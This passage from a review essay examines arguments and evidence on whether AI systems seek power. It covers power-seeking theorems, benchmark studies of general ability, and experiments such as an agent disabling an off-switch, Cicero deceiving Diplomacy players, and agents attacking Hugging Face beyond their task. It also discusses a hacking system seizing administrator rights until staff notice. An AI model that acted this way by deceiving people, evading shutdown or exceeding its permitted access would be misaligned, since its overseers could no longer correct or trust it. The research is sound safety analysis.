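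A procedure that picks its final outcome at random also meets the condition, even though it has no goal. But it must be able to bring about whatever outcome it picks. Turner and Tadepalli compare this with driving to a randomly chosen destination, which takes much more skill than turning the steering wheel at random. The theorem therefore still requires considerable competence, though no longer perfection.

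"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power" uses *Montezuma's Revenge*, an adventure game in which the player moves through rooms full of traps and treasure, to illustrate how an agent's skill affects how retargetable it is, meaning how much changing its goal can change its behaviour. Far more final screens are possible outside the first room than inside it, so most goals about the final screen favour leaving. DQN, an early learning algorithm, explores too badly to get out of the first room, so no choice of rewards can make it leave. An algorithm that can explore three more rooms can also find a sword. If it stays in the first room because it values a key more than the sword, swapping the two values makes it leave to get the sword. The paper predicts that Go-Explore, a later algorithm that explores much better, is even more retargetable.

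Turner and Tadepalli apply the same reasoning to the real world. They thought the agents of 2022 were safe to train because those agents couldn't learn the complicated behaviour needed to stay on against their designers' wishes. An agent would have to be "sufficiently intelligent" before new rewards could steer it towards outcomes that require power. In the game, however, that only means being good at exploring one level, and knowing chemistry wouldn't help Go-Explore do that. The theorem applies equally to specialists and generalists that can reach the power-requiring outcomes.

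Turner (2022) adds in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* that the share of settings leading to power-seeking grows with the amount of power at stake. The thesis opens with two stories of humanity losing control, which he calls implausibly specific. In one, highly intelligent agents collude to take resources from people. In the other, thousands of narrow systems compete for people's attention and money, as advertising software already does, until nobody can get rid of the systems. His theorems apply mainly to the first story, since the second doesn't require an agent that reasons about keeping its options open.

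### Goals that training leaves open

Developers reward the behaviour they like, which rules out many goals, so an AI's goals aren't chosen at random. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) examine how much of the result still holds after training.

The training-compatible goal set consists of all the reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training. Both "get the coin" and "reach the end" are consistent with the agent's behaviour in training, but they require different behaviour when the coin is somewhere else.

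Suppose the agent enters a new situation where it can either shut down or carry on, and can reach only states it never visited in training. Training has not constrained how the agent values those states, so swapping their values would not change anything it did in training, and the counting argument applies again. If the agent is patient enough, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals compatible with its training behaviour favour avoiding shutdown, where n is the number of reachable states it could keep returning to. With three such states, this minimum is three quarters, as at the fork.

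Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a goal and that training picks this goal at random from those compatible with the training. They also assume finitely many states and actions, no negative rewards, a high discount factor (γ), and no way back from the new situation to any state seen in training. The last assumption suits a game-playing program in an unfamiliar level better than a language model, whose training data includes many descriptions of shutdown and may include shutdown requests.

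The assumption that goals are drawn at random is also doubtful, and it could overstate or understate the danger. Training might favour simple, harmless goals. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that it could instead strengthen dangerous ones. An AI with misaligned goals might behave well while it expected its supervisors to penalise bad behaviour, and the high rewards it earned would then reinforce those goals. This argument concerns AGI-level systems that understand how people are training them, so it assumes much more than skill at reaching outcomes and relies on generality more than the other arguments considered here.

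### Which option gives more power?

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, looks for a result that doesn't depend on the formal framework of reinforcement learning. He uses decision trees, which contain choices, chance events and final outcomes. Each of an agent's possible strategies gives it a lottery, meaning a probability for every outcome. An agent has more power if it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

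His agents always maximise expected utility, but their goals are random. No outcome is more likely than another to be the favourite, every pattern of preferences is possible, and agents that are indifferent between all outcomes have probability zero. He distinguishes three strengths of instrumental convergence. It is weak if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful option as the other one, strict if the agent is more likely to choose the more powerful option, and absolute if the agent chooses it with probability 1. The strength depends on what "wider" means.

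| How option A gives more power than option B | What a random agent does |
|---|---|
| A offers every lottery that B offers, and others too | It is more likely to choose A |
| A extends B's range in every direction | It chooses A with probability 1 |
| A offers B's lotteries and others, but only after someone relabels the outcomes | It is at least as likely to choose A |
| A extends B's range in every direction after relabelling | It is more likely to choose A |

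Survival normally meets at least the condition in the top row because, in a slightly idealised case, an agent that keeps running could do nothing and get the same lottery as if it had shut down. Extra money or computing power may come close to extending the range in every direction if it helps with whatever the agent wants, and then the agent will also accept some small risk to get it.

In most real choices, though, gaining one option means giving up another. Tarsney proves that no definition of power can rank every pair of options and still predict what random agents will tend to choose. His proof compares two kinds of control over four possible outcomes. A veto lets the agent rule out one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. A boost lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others.

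An agent that would be happy with three of the outcomes and hates the fourth should use the veto to rule that one out, which gives it an expected utility of 1 instead of 5/6. An agent that wants only one outcome should use the boost to make it more likely, which gives it 1/2 instead of 1/3. You can't say which option agents will prefer unless you know whether they tend to be easy or hard to please. A hacking agent could face a similar choice between keeping a small, well-hidden foothold in a network and seizing many more machines at the risk of losing everything. You couldn't predict its choice just from the idea that agents want power.

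The difficulty mostly goes away when an agent could gain near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such power would be attractive under nearly every goal, unless the agent expected to do very well without it or would have to sacrifice a great deal to get it. Tarsney therefore thinks instrumental convergence better predicts the behaviour of AI systems with a good chance of gaining such power than that of systems that face many strong rivals, as even the most powerful people do now.

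A system could have near-absolute power over everything relevant to its goals without controlling the whole world. If those goals concern only what happens on one company's computers, full administrator rights could be enough, at least until the staff notice and intervene.

### How skill changes the motive

Tarsney leaves open how often agents would choose to seek power when they might fail and end up worse off. In a made-up example that illustrates the question, an agent can either make a bid for power, which succeeds with probability p, or choose a safe alternative. Success has a utility of 1 and failure 0. The utility of the safe alternative varies from goal to goal and is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

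The bid has an expected utility of p, so the agent makes it whenever the safe alternative is worth less than p. The share of goals that favour the bid is therefore also p. If the agent has a 1% chance of success, the bid is worthwhile for one goal in a hundred, and at 90% it is worthwhile for nine in ten. The goals are the same in both cases, and only the agent's skill differs. A developer who tests a weak model and finds that it never seeks power has therefore learned little about what a stronger model with the same goals would do.

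The result depends on how good the safe alternative is. If it is worth between 0.8 and 1 under every goal, no agent will bid for power with less than an 80% chance of success. At a 90% chance, half of the goals favour the bid, and at 95%, three quarters do. This is one reason Carlsmith so strongly emphasises what an AI stands to lose by going rogue.

The p that shapes the motive is the agent's own estimate, which may be wrong. An overconfident agent might try and fail.

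### Useful to have or worth pursuing

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), accepts that power would often be useful to have but denies that this makes it rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he won't try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. He adds that saying "costs will be low for a superintelligence" already assumes something about its desires, since a cost is just something an agent doesn't want.

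He imagines Sia, a superintelligent agent whose desires are drawn at random. He proves that in any one-off choice between two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. In a choice among three, she has at least a 25% chance of picking each one.

This result differs from the three quarters at the fork because the two describe outcomes differently. In the decisions Gallow considers most realistic, an outcome includes what Sia did to bring it about, and she may care about that as well. If she loves calculating the digits of π, she may not want to stop to fight the engineers. In a one-off choice with random desires, she is as likely to leave a switch alone as to disable it. Gallow accepts that the preference for staying on returns when staying on leads to further choices. He finds that Sia tends to prefer acts that allow more choices later, acts that leave less to chance and, in many simple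 decisions, acts that preserve her current desires. He finds no general bias towards gathering resources or improving her own mind.

He also doesn't think that a bias towards later choices amounts to a bias towards survival. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same choice again. If she picks a complete plan at the start and sticks to it, she is much more likely to play, because many more plans begin that way. The case is contrived, since shutdown usually removes choices, but it shows that the details of a decision can reverse the result. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes another bias he describes, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

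*The Veto Variable* (2026) answers Gallow with an argument that doesn't depend on counting goals or drawing them at random. If achieving a goal requires a system to keep running for some time, then shutting it down too early makes the goal harder to achieve, whatever the goal is. This is correct, and is essentially Russell's point about the coffee. But it shows only that early shutdown is a loss, not how large the loss is compared with everything else the system cares about. It also doesn't give the system a reason to gather resources. Gallow's example is an agent that wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. It would be irrational for that agent to stop to build up its powers.

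### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad breaks the argument into three claims of increasing strength:

- Goal Realization: there are things, such as power, that would make an agent more likely to achieve a wide range of goals.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

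Bostrom's definition of instrumental convergence moves straight from Goal Realization to Goal Pursuit. Carlsmith's conclusion, Thorstad argues, needs Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

The main obstacle to getting that far is that agents have several goals. Money would help Thorstad with many of his, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. In the made-up example, this lowers the value of success but doesn't change p, the chance of success. If power gained by hurting people is worth only 0.3 to an agent, the share of goals that favour the bid is 0.3 × p, which can't exceed 30% however skilled the agent becomes.

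He also thinks the theorems don't prove what the argument needs. In Turner and colleagues' sense, an agent that puts itself in the best position to save the whales is seeking power. Tarsney similarly points out that one agent's power needn't reduce another's. If friends ordering pizza will all go along with whatever anyone suggests, each has absolute power over the toppings. Power becomes at least partly competitive when agents want different things and won't defer to one another, but he leaves the exact conditions to future work.

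Thorstad also objects to counting states. Suppose engineers replace the single "off" state with Dreamland, a network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and from which it can never return. If nine dream states replace "off" at the fork, nine of the twelve places where the robot could end up are in Dreamland, and three quarters of goals now favour entering it. Either engineers can fix the problem this way, or a sensible agent would value all the dream states about equally, in which case counting states was never a good guide to what it would do. This objection seriously weakens arguments based on fractions of goals, but it weakens *The Veto Variable* much less, because an agent with unfinished work still won't finish it in Dreamland.

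He makes a related point about rearranging an agent's values. A man who helps an old lady across the street might have robbed her if his values had been swapped, but that doesn't make it a matter of luck that he didn't. Krakovna and Kramar have a partial reply, since training can leave some values unsettled, but this reply applies only to unfamiliar situations and only if their other assumptions hold.

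In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, an earlier version of the argument, Thorstad (2024) also objects that the theorems treat agents as clever enough to defeat humanity but model their minds too simply to include a reason not to. Müller and Cannon make a similar objection about their imaginary Go program.

Replies to the point about several goals don't fully answer it. One reply is that a single utility function can represent many goals at once, including scruples, so random agents already include some that are averse to seizing power. Tarsney suggests that, if we know nothing about an agent, an aversion to power is no more likely than a liking for it, so random agents might still lean towards power on balance. But people who design and test a system know something about it, and Tarsney offers no argument that real AI systems will have anything like random goals.

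The other answer is that an AI's scruples may be weaker than Thorstad's. He thinks language models already understand morality rather well. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it said no and gave sensible reasons. But what a model says it would do is weak evidence of what it will do. The agents that attacked Hugging Face recognised that the attack was beyond their task and went ahead anyway. That is some evidence for Goal Pursuit when there is little to gain, but it falls far short of Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne explain why the difference matters. A state can want power without wanting to wipe out its rivals, since it may care at least a little about the people who live in them.

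Thorstad's reply depends on the breadth of a system's training. He expects a system trained on nearly all areas of human knowledge to understand what people want, and he notes that many of the best-known examples of AI pursuing the wrong goal come from very simple programs. If he is right, his objection applies most strongly to general systems, which have learned about fairness and law among other subjects. It applies less to a specialist system that developers have trained only to break into computers. Such a system may have nothing to weigh against the value of more access, and inside a network its p could be high.

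## Statistical studies of whether AI abilities rise together

A hacking system that knew nothing about fairness or law would matter only if someone could build it. If hacking skill always rose together with every other skill, any AI that outdid the best human hackers would also be good at chemistry and business, and the dispute about specialists would be mostly theoretical. Researchers have looked for this pattern in language models' scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Their methods come from psychologists' work on human intelligence tests, with each model treated as a test-taker.

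### Components and factors

The psychologist Charles Spearman observed in 1904 that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed that a single quantity, g, explains this. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out that g concerns how abilities correlate across a population, not how many abilities anyone has. So g differs from general intelligence in Legg and Hutter's sense, which is a property of a single agent. A group of systems could have a very strong g even if all of them were bad at nearly everything.

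To look for g in AI, researchers start with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the columns that captures the most variance, or spread, in the models' scores. This sum is the first component, and later components capture the remaining variance. If every benchmark separated the models exactly the same way, the first component would capture all the variance, and one number per model would be enough to reconstruct the table.

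How much it captures depends on the correlations between benchmarks. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. If every pair among k benchmarks has the same correlation r, and r isn't negative, the first component's share of the variance is

(1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

The first principal component explains about 8% of the variance in scores if 12 benchmarks are unrelated, and about 82% if they all correlate with one another at 0.8. In human tests, the share is typically 40–60%, according to Krakauer.

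Factor analysis is similar but leaves out the part of each score that no other benchmark shares, so its percentages aren't strictly comparable with those from principal components. Researchers often run the same calculation on a table of random numbers and keep only the components or factors from the real data that are larger than those from the random table.

### One large factor

Early studies found different numbers of factors. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell and colleagues, 2023) found three in the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks: reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) found one dominant factor in a much larger sample. Ilić and Gignac thought "achievement" described what the models had better than "intelligence", because they saw little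 evidence that the models could handle unfamiliar problems. Ruan and colleagues (2024) used a few principal components to predict how models would do on other tasks, including tasks for agents.

Later work mostly supports a single large factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found only one factor worth keeping. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found one that explained almost 70% of the variance, with up to three factors above chance. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed a leaderboard as it stood on 6 July 2026. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, used only benchmarks created since 2023.

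| Study | Data | Share of variance explained by the largest component or factor |
|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models, 12 tests | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models, 10 tests | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 tests | 90% |
| Zhu | 96 model configurations, 12 tests | 79% |
| Epoch AI | Models with at least 8 scores, missing scores estimated from similar models | About half |

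The study of 156 models and the study of 96 configurations in the table both use scores from the company Artificial Analysis, so they are not fully independent. Krakauer's 90% comes from only five tests and from models as far apart as Llama 2 and o1-preview.

Zhu's study is the most relevant to power, because four of its tests imitate paid professional work or jobs that an agent does with tools. These four tests did not form a factor of their own, by a rule Zhu had chosen in advance, as they should have if such work needed a separate ability. A model's average score on the other tests predicted 77% of the variance in its scores on these four, and using three factors instead of one average raised this to 81%. The improvement disappeared with another family of prediction methods, though these fitted the data less well. General ability therefore predicts most of the variation in how well current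 models do this kind of work, though perhaps not all.

### Newer and bigger models

Tests agree partly because they compare old models with new ones. Epoch AI gives the example of a test with results for models ranging from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Models that far apart will rank the same way on almost any test.

When Krakauer subtracted the trend over time, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. Zhu made a similar adjustment using factor analysis, and the share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the true change could have been anything from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) argues that the dominant factor appears to be a proxy for model size. Adjusting for size lowered the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48.

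Whether to remove such trends depends on the question. For a customer choosing between two models released this month, it doesn't matter that both are better than GPT-2. But someone asking whether the first AI with superhuman hacking skills will also be capable at many other tasks has reason to keep the trend, since it shows that developers have so far improved many abilities at once.

Krakauer thinks that the general factor is weakening. It explained 92% of the variance in scores among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% among seven from the following six months, and 64% among four released after that, when companies began to build models specialised in reasoning. The last figure is very weak evidence, because four models can differ along at most three independent dimensions, so the first component would explain at least a third of the variance even if the scores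 were random.

He also removed the first component and found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He takes this as a sign of specialisation under the general factor, but much of it follows from the arithmetic. The five tests have almost equal weights in the component, so what is left of each model's scores has to nearly cancel out. If the tests also have similar amounts of variance left, the average correlation must be close to −0.25 whatever the models are like. The pairs that stayed positively correlated are more informative: competition mathematics with graduate-level science (0.59), and school arithmetic with short programming tasks (0.53).

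### Epoch's index and two explanations

Epoch AI also publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks into one scale. Very few models have taken all the tests, because a test stops being useful once most new models get nearly everything right. Epoch AI therefore uses the results of models that have taken several tests to work out how hard each test is compared with the others. A model scores higher on the index if it does better on harder tests.

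Epoch AI converts an index value back into an expected score with an S-shaped curve, which can be written as

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the test and a is the steepness of the curve. On a made-up test with D = 140 and a = 0.1, a model at 130 should score about 27% and one at 150 about 73%. The distances on this scale depend on the choice of curve. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that the same is true of IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 needn't be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100.

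The case for using a single scale is that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch found a median correlation of 0.73 between models' rankings on different benchmarks. It sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, and gives median correlations of 0.79 within a category and 0.68 between categories. (Its more detailed explanation swaps these two numbers, but they are close either way.) A model's skill at mathematics therefore predicts its skill at coding almost as well as its performance on one coding benchmark predicts its performance on another.

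Epoch's component analysis also found a second component beyond general ability, though it was only borderline significant. It separated models that were good at operating computers and other agent tasks, but weaker at vision and hard mathematics, from models with the opposite profile. Epoch named it "Claudiness" because the five models at the top were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while the five at the bottom all came from OpenAI.

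Epoch describes two worlds that could produce such data. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and developers can only raise that ability. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and developers have to work on each, which they do because customers want models that can do everything. Benchmark scores would look roughly the same in both worlds.

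Whether we live in the deep world or the contingent one matters more for the question of dangerous specialists than any of the percentages. In the deep world, nobody could make a superhuman hacker without making it good at nearly everything else. In the contingent world, a developer could make one without those other skills by not paying for them, and the breadth of current models would be largely a commercial decision. AlphaGo seems to fit the contingent world. Early language models seem to fit the deep one, because they beat specialised programs at many language tasks after training mostly on ordinary web text.

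Epoch counts Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch considers the amount developers spend on specialised training data to be stronger evidence. This isn't decisive either, since training on one industry's tasks might also improve performance on other industries' tasks.

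### Strong at one task and weak at the next

Current systems are uneven by human standards. Toner's *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* describes an AI that ran a small shop for Anthropic's staff. It sometimes made up the address for payments, sold metal objects at a loss because it hadn't looked up what they cost, and told a customer it would be waiting by the shop in a navy blazer and a red tie. "Jagged", the usual word for this mixture of strengths and weaknesses, comes from a study co-written by Ethan Mollick. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) propose that developers measure where each model is strong and where it is weak.

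This unevenness is compatible with a very strong general factor. Suppose three models score 90, 95 and 99 out of 100 at hacking, and 10, 15 and 19 at running a business. The correlation is exactly 1, even though all three are excellent at hacking and very bad at running a business. Factor studies can't detect this unevenness because they compare models with one another, not with people. Zhu, for example, first rescaled every test to have the same average. A correlation of 1 would mean only that, among the models tested, those better at hacking are also better at running a business.

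An AI can also be better at some parts of a single skill on Carlsmith's list than at others. Scientific research is one of the listed skills, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how often the company's coding agents finished research tasks without human help. As EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports, OpenAI estimated that between 1 August and 18 October the agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. People may also find the second task harder, so the gap might overstate how uneven the agents are by human standards. Still, the gap shows that "good at AI research" is too coarse a description to predict whether an AI could do such research alone, because an agent that fails at one essential step still needs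 a person or another system for that step.

Hacking includes finding a flaw in software and building an exploit, which uses the flaw to do something unauthorised. The best-studied case is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave only to selected organisations in April 2026. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which test exploit-building, into a hacking version of its index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The British government's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, also found a significant improvement in simulated multi-step attacks.

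Epoch was much less sure about finding flaws. Twenty-one organisations reported 142% more serious flaws in April than the 2025 level, and 262% more in May. However, Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the work, so older models might have found many of the same flaws with a similar budget. The security start-up AISLE said even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already checked.

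Epoch compared Mythos Preview's hacking ability only with the earlier trend in hacking, so the result doesn't show that its hacking improved more than its general ability. If its general ability also jumped, the result fits the deep world just as well.

### The odds of a lopsided model

We can use a correlation to estimate roughly how likely a model of average general ability is to be very good at hacking. Suppose that scores for hacking and general ability both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and correlate at r. Among models of exactly average general ability, the mean hacking score is the same as for all models, but the standard deviation (a measure of spread) shrinks from 1 to √(1 − r²). If r is 0.8, it shrinks to 0.6, so a hacking score two standard deviations above the mean for all models is 2 / 0.6 = 3.33 standard deviations above the mean within this group. The chance of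 a score at least that high is about 0.04%.

| Correlation | Chance of such a hacking score, average general ability | Chance of such a hacking score, general ability two standard deviations above average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 0.5 | 1% | 12% |
| 0.8 | 0.04% | 25% |

Both positive correlations are realistic. The average correlation between tests was 0.79 in Zhu's data and 0.48 in Kearns's after he adjusted for size. At a correlation of 0.8, about one average model in 2,300 would be an exceptional hacker, and the leaderboard Zhu used had only 548 configurations. At 0.5, the figure would be about one in 95. The trends that inflate the correlations therefore greatly affect how surprising a lopsided model would be.

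The calculation treats models as if developers drew them at random from the existing population, but a developer can deliberately build a hacking specialist, as DeepMind built AlphaGo to play Go. "Average" is also a high standard, because the average model on a leaderboard can write essays, translate and program. Scoring two standard deviations above other models at hacking also doesn't mean outperforming the best human hackers. If all models improve enough, even one with a below-average hacking score could outperform them.

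The samples also leave out almost every system that would count against the general factor. Zhu kept only models with scores on at least eight benchmarks, as did Epoch's component analysis. This is a sensible way to avoid gaps in the data, but it excludes programs that do only one thing, such as AlphaGo and AlphaFold. The studies are therefore good evidence that general-purpose language models improve across the board, but they provide very little evidence about systems built for one task.

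These studies also include little evidence about some of the skills that bring power. Epoch's categories don't include persuasion, and Zhu's tests cover academic knowledge, scientific coding, finding information in long documents, following instructions and paid work. Good tests of political strategy are scarce, partly because nobody can rerun an election to see whether different advice would have worked. Researchers mostly don't know whether models become more persuasive as they get better at mathematics.

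Finally, two abilities can rise together without either requiring the other. Pupils who are good at Latin are often good at mathematics too, but mathematics doesn't require Latin. Conversely, an ability such as understanding written instructions might be essential for hacking but not show up in the correlations, because every model in the sample has it to the same degree. To find out which abilities a superhuman hacker needs, researchers would have to train systems that lack particular abilities and test how well they can hack.

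## Experiments with game-playing systems and language-model agents

Programs trained on a single game lack nearly every other ability, so they are useful for studying whether power-seeking can occur without general intelligence. Between 2017 and 2022, such programs learned to seize objects, disable an off-switch and betray human allies, but only inside their games. More recent experiments put language models in simulated offices and computer systems. The models' behaviour looks much more like the power-seeking people worry about, but its causes are harder to identify.

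### Hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek using reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards. The arena had walls, two ramps and three to nine movable boxes. Agents could grab objects or lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object could unlock it. Each hider got +1 when every hider was out of sight and −1 when a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers got the reverse. Neither team got rewards for handling boxes or ramps.

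At first the hiders ran and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders began to build shelters out of boxes and lock them in place. The seekers needed another 75 million games to learn to use the ramps to get in. Within 10 million more games, the hiders had learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there before building. The researchers expected no further strategies to emerge, but after 380 million games in total the seekers had learned to ride on top of a box to the shelter. The hiders then learned to lock every box first.

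In this game, power is exclusive control of objects. The hiders locked the ramps to keep them from the seekers, a clear case of an instrumental goal. The agents that learned to do this were tiny by current standards (about 1.6 million adjustable parameters), but they learned it through an enormous amount of practice. Nothing in the results suggests that a hider could work out that it should keep an unfamiliar object from the other team.

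The behaviour depended on competition and on the amount and variety of training. Agents that learned from much smaller batches of experience never reached the stage of locking the ramps, and agents trained in less varied arenas developed fewer strategies. Baker and colleagues also retrained the hide-and-seek agents on other tasks, including navigation, keeping track of hidden objects, and building. On several of these, the agents learned faster or ended up better than agents that started from scratch, but the differences were not drastic, so becoming very good at controlling objects in the game had not made them much better at other tasks.

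### An off-switch on a small board

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a set of tests from DeepMind, includes a simpler case. An agent on a small board earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses one for each step. The direct route goes through a square that has a 50% chance of holding the agent there until the game ends. A button off this route disables the interruption, giving the agent power in the sense of freedom from being stopped.

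*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses the test, reports that the direct route takes eight steps and scores 42, while the detour to the button takes twelve and scores 38. An interrupted agent keeps losing a point per step and finishes a 100-step game on −100. The direct route therefore averages (42 − 100) / 2 = −29 points, 67 fewer than pressing the button.

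Leike and colleagues trained two learning algorithms on this board. A2C learned to press the button, but Rainbow did not. The board and the rewards were the same for both, and neither program could do anything else, so the difference came from how they learn. A2C judges an action by what actually happened afterwards, including the times it got stuck. Rainbow estimates what an action would be worth if the agent could always follow its best plan from then on, so an interruption doesn't count against the corridor. (The researchers had to adjust Rainbow slightly to get this result.)

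A system can therefore learn to disable an off-switch without having a concept of one, which counts against the view that resisting shutdown requires general intelligence. But Rainbow did not press the button, even though doing so would have earned more reward. The theorems about staying on would not cover this case if they applied only to optimal behaviour.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave four language models a text version of the same test. The text showed the board and the available moves but did not explain the rewards or dangers. The safety score is the reward from games without an interruption.

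| Model | Average reward | Average safety score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | −46.6 | −45.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | −33.4 | −17.8 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | −8.9 | 30.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | −1.6 | 41.3 |

The last model's apparent near-perfect acceptance of interruption came from a misunderstanding. Çağatan and Zhao read its reasoning and found that it had mistaken the interruption square for an item to collect. It walked straight in, got stuck, and concluded that it must have picked the item up. GPT-4.1-mini's very low score is also poor evidence of resistance. These games lasted 50 steps, so an agent that never reaches the goal scores −50, and this model evidently almost never reached it. Both models were mostly confused, but their scores alone would have suggested that one had good values and the other might have bad ones.

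### Cicero

Meta's Cicero played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private, make promises that aren't binding, and then all move at once. They compete for supply centres, which are marked territories on a map of Europe, and a player who controls more than half of them wins. Supply centres are a good model of power because they also let a player keep more armies and fleets, which help capture more centres.

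Cicero had two main parts. A planner predicted what the other players would do and chose Cicero's moves, and a language model turned the plans into messages. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues describe in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* how they trained the language model on internet text and then on conversations from about 40,000 online games. They entered Cicero anonymously in 40 games against people in 2022. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game.

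Cicero's developers tried to make it honest by basing its messages on the moves it planned to make. In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) examined game transcripts and found that it still deceived people. In one game, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to defend England against an invasion there, and once England believed this, it told Germany they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues point out that a later change of plan can't explain the false promise, because Cicero had already agreed to the invasion when it made the promise. After a ten-minute outage, Cicero also told a player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. Park and colleagues suggest that this lie may have helped Cicero by making it seem human, but it may also just be what online players tend to say when they have been away.

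A later study, *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024), suggests that Cicero is much less skilled at manipulation than it had seemed. Cicero played 24 games with a total of 69 human players, who knew that a machine was taking part. It won 20 of them, but when it tried to talk a human into a different move, it succeeded only 10.9% of the time, compared with 21.1% for humans persuading other humans. It broke commitments in 0.76% of its messages to humans, compared with 1.5% of messages between humans. The figures for broken commitments are rough, because about half of the cases that the researchers' software flagged were false alarms.

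Wongkamjan and colleagues also tested how much Cicero's messages affected its results. In 180 games between copies of Cicero, they let three of the seven copies send messages and varied the content. Copies sending the most useful kind of message gained only about 0.2 more supply centres than copies sending messages taken at random from old games, and the true effect could easily have been zero. By comparison, copies playing France gained 2.8 more centres than copies playing Russia. Cicero's success on the board therefore seems to have come almost entirely from strategy, and people who read the transcripts and credited its wins to persuasion were probably mistaken.

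### Why the behaviour stayed inside the games

A hide-and-seek agent could observe the objects and players around it, move around, and grab and lock objects. It could not observe or affect the computer running the simulation. The gridworld agent's off-switch was a square on the board, and pressing the button could not stop DeepMind from ending the program. Training rewarded both systems only for results in the game, so they would not have learned from an accidental effect outside it.

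Cicero is a less clear-cut case because its language model had learned from text about the wider world and its messages reached real people. However, its planner considered only moves in Diplomacy, and the messages served those moves. Cicero could plan to get a player's support for an attack on Bulgaria, but not to get that player to send it money. Its knowledge of the world and its ability to plan were in separate parts, which exchanged information only about the game.

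Park and colleagues mention similar behavior in other narrow systems. A poker program bluffed people into folding, and simulated organisms learned to play dead during a test meant to remove the fastest replicators. Together with hide-and-seek and the gridworld, these cases show that taking resources, deceiving opponents or evading control doesn't require general intelligence. They leave open whether *dangerous* power-seeking does, because nothing these systems gained was worth anything outside the game or simulation. Someone who thinks a few skills are enough still has to show that a narrow system could do the same where the resources are real.

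### Blackmail in a fictional company

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) found no public examples of AI systems seeking power against their designers' wishes. The closest evidence from language models concerned what they said. Earlier research had found that larger models, and models with more training on human feedback, were more likely to express a desire to gain power and avoid shutdown.

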